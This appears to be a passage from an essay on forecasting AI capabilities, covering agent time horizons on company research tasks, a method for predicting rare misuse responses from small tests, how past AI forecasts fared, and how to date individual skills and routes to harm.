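OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how coding agents contribute to the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). Success evidently depends on the type of task as well as its length.

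Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such data to argue that METR's curve badly overstates what AI can do in practice. Naam estimates that METR-style horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as the horizon on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as the one on Google's. By Naam's figures, OpenAI's internal horizon is about 12 minutes. If internal horizons were growing as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean that they trail METR's by about 18 months. Naam finds that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October, which would mean the lag is growing.

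These ratios depend on Naam's conversion of Epoch Capabilities Index scores into METR horizons, which may be inaccurate. Some of the companies' tasks may also be impossible for anyone, an objection that Naam discusses. A few such tasks can greatly shorten an 80% horizon. Suppose that GPT-5 faced tasks like METR's, except that 15% were impossible. To succeed on 80% overall, it would have to succeed on 94% of the rest, so its 80% horizon would fall from 25 minutes to about 5. Its 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to about 88. Comparing companies' 50% horizons with METR's would therefore be a fairer test of Naam's argument.

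### Forecasting rare behavior

Even after a model exists, testers may not see what it can do until millions of people use it, because behavior too rare to show up in a test can still occur many times a day in deployment.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for forecasting rare behaviors from small tests. It uses each query's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to that query will show the behavior. A query that the model refuses nearly every time may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million, which a single refusal would not reveal.

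The method extrapolates from the most dangerous queries in the test. Suppose a tester measures these probabilities for 1,000 queries and finds that the top 1% have a probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and the top 0.1% at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, as the queries became ten times rarer. The tester assumes that it will keep shrinking by the same proportion, to 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. Among 100,000 queries, the tester should expect the worst one to produce the behavior about 1.7% of the time. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities in each test.

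The tests covered four models, two versions each of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, with queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Each forecast used 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 72% of the time. Of the forecasts that used 900 queries to predict misuse at 90,000, 86% were that close. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

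The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Such errors matter little when both the forecast and the true value are negligible, but a developer would not know in advance which forecasts would miss.

Like the hold-out guarantee, the method assumes that test queries come from the same source as deployment queries. This held in the study because one language model wrote all the queries from the same instructions. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers, as real ones would. When skill is item-specific, changing the approach can matter more than any number of extra queries. In the museum example, even a correct forecast for 100,000 questions about alarms would not cover requests for a letter from an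 invented museum.

Jones and colleagues' method would help a developer most in deciding how widely to release a model whose likely uses are already well known. It does not forecast what the next model will do.

### How past forecasts turned out

Most forecasts based on benchmarks have been too pessimistic, but they should have been too optimistic if uneven skill made AI progress slower than it looked. *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and AI company leaders slightly overestimated it.

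Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of the year, but it had already reached $100 billion in July. Revenue is useful evidence because customers pay for results on their own tasks, although they may pay for a product that does only part of a job.

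Mathematics produced the largest surprise. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem such as a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's computer-checked solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because Todd expected AI to be worse at having new insights than at solving hard problems with known answers. That expectation closely resembles the argument from unsystematic competence, and it was wrong about mathematics.

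Todd also attributes the forecasting errors to people mistaking exponential growth for linear growth. If a score goes from 2% to 4%, many people expect 6% next, but this kind of progress doubles the score each time, to 8%, 16% and 32%. Forecasters did better on slower-moving outcomes, and most correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Some forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that, by their measures, progress in 2025 was roughly 65% as fast as in their scenario. They later revised this to about 75% as more data came in.

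An early judgment that a forecast has failed can also be wrong. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March, after Opus 4.6 was estimated at 12 hours, Cotra thought this prediction was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's November figure was 27 hours, close to the original prediction, though METR had changed the tasks by then.

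### Using the trend to date one skill

Aggregate trends have been regular enough to be useful for forecasting, and uneven skill has not prevented fast progress. But an accurate aggregate forecast can hide large errors in its parts. Lifland and Kokotajlo's scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose only to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. Yet METR's 80% coding horizon grew at almost exactly the pace in a central version of their model. Both measure programming, but a forecaster who knew only that overall progress was at 65% of the predicted pace would have been wrong about each.

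The errors also went in both directions. Most people underestimated progress on FrontierMath, but survey respondents overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, expecting 88% by the end of 2025 when the actual figure was 81%. A forecaster cannot correct for this by shifting every date by the same amount. The general factor helps predict only what benchmarks have in common, and Krakauer's small samples suggest that they may have less in common than before.

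The aggregate is still a better starting point than no trend. A forecaster can measure how far one skill has lagged behind the aggregate and add that delay to the forecast. If screen-based work has been two years behind software, for example, the forecaster can reasonably expect it to stay roughly two years behind until new evidence appears. But developers could close such a gap quickly with better tools or more training on that kind of work. Many dangerous skills also have no past record to extrapolate, because nobody can safely test the real task.

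Forecasters must also allow for several routes to the same harm. Suppose that a route has ten steps, and that models become able to do each step on a different date, with a standard deviation of six months. The route is complete only when models can do all ten steps, which will typically happen about nine months after the average date. If there are 100 such routes with no steps in common, the first will typically be complete less than two months after the average date. A developer that tracked only one of them would therefore typically expect the danger about seven months too late, though the error would be smaller if the routes shared steps.
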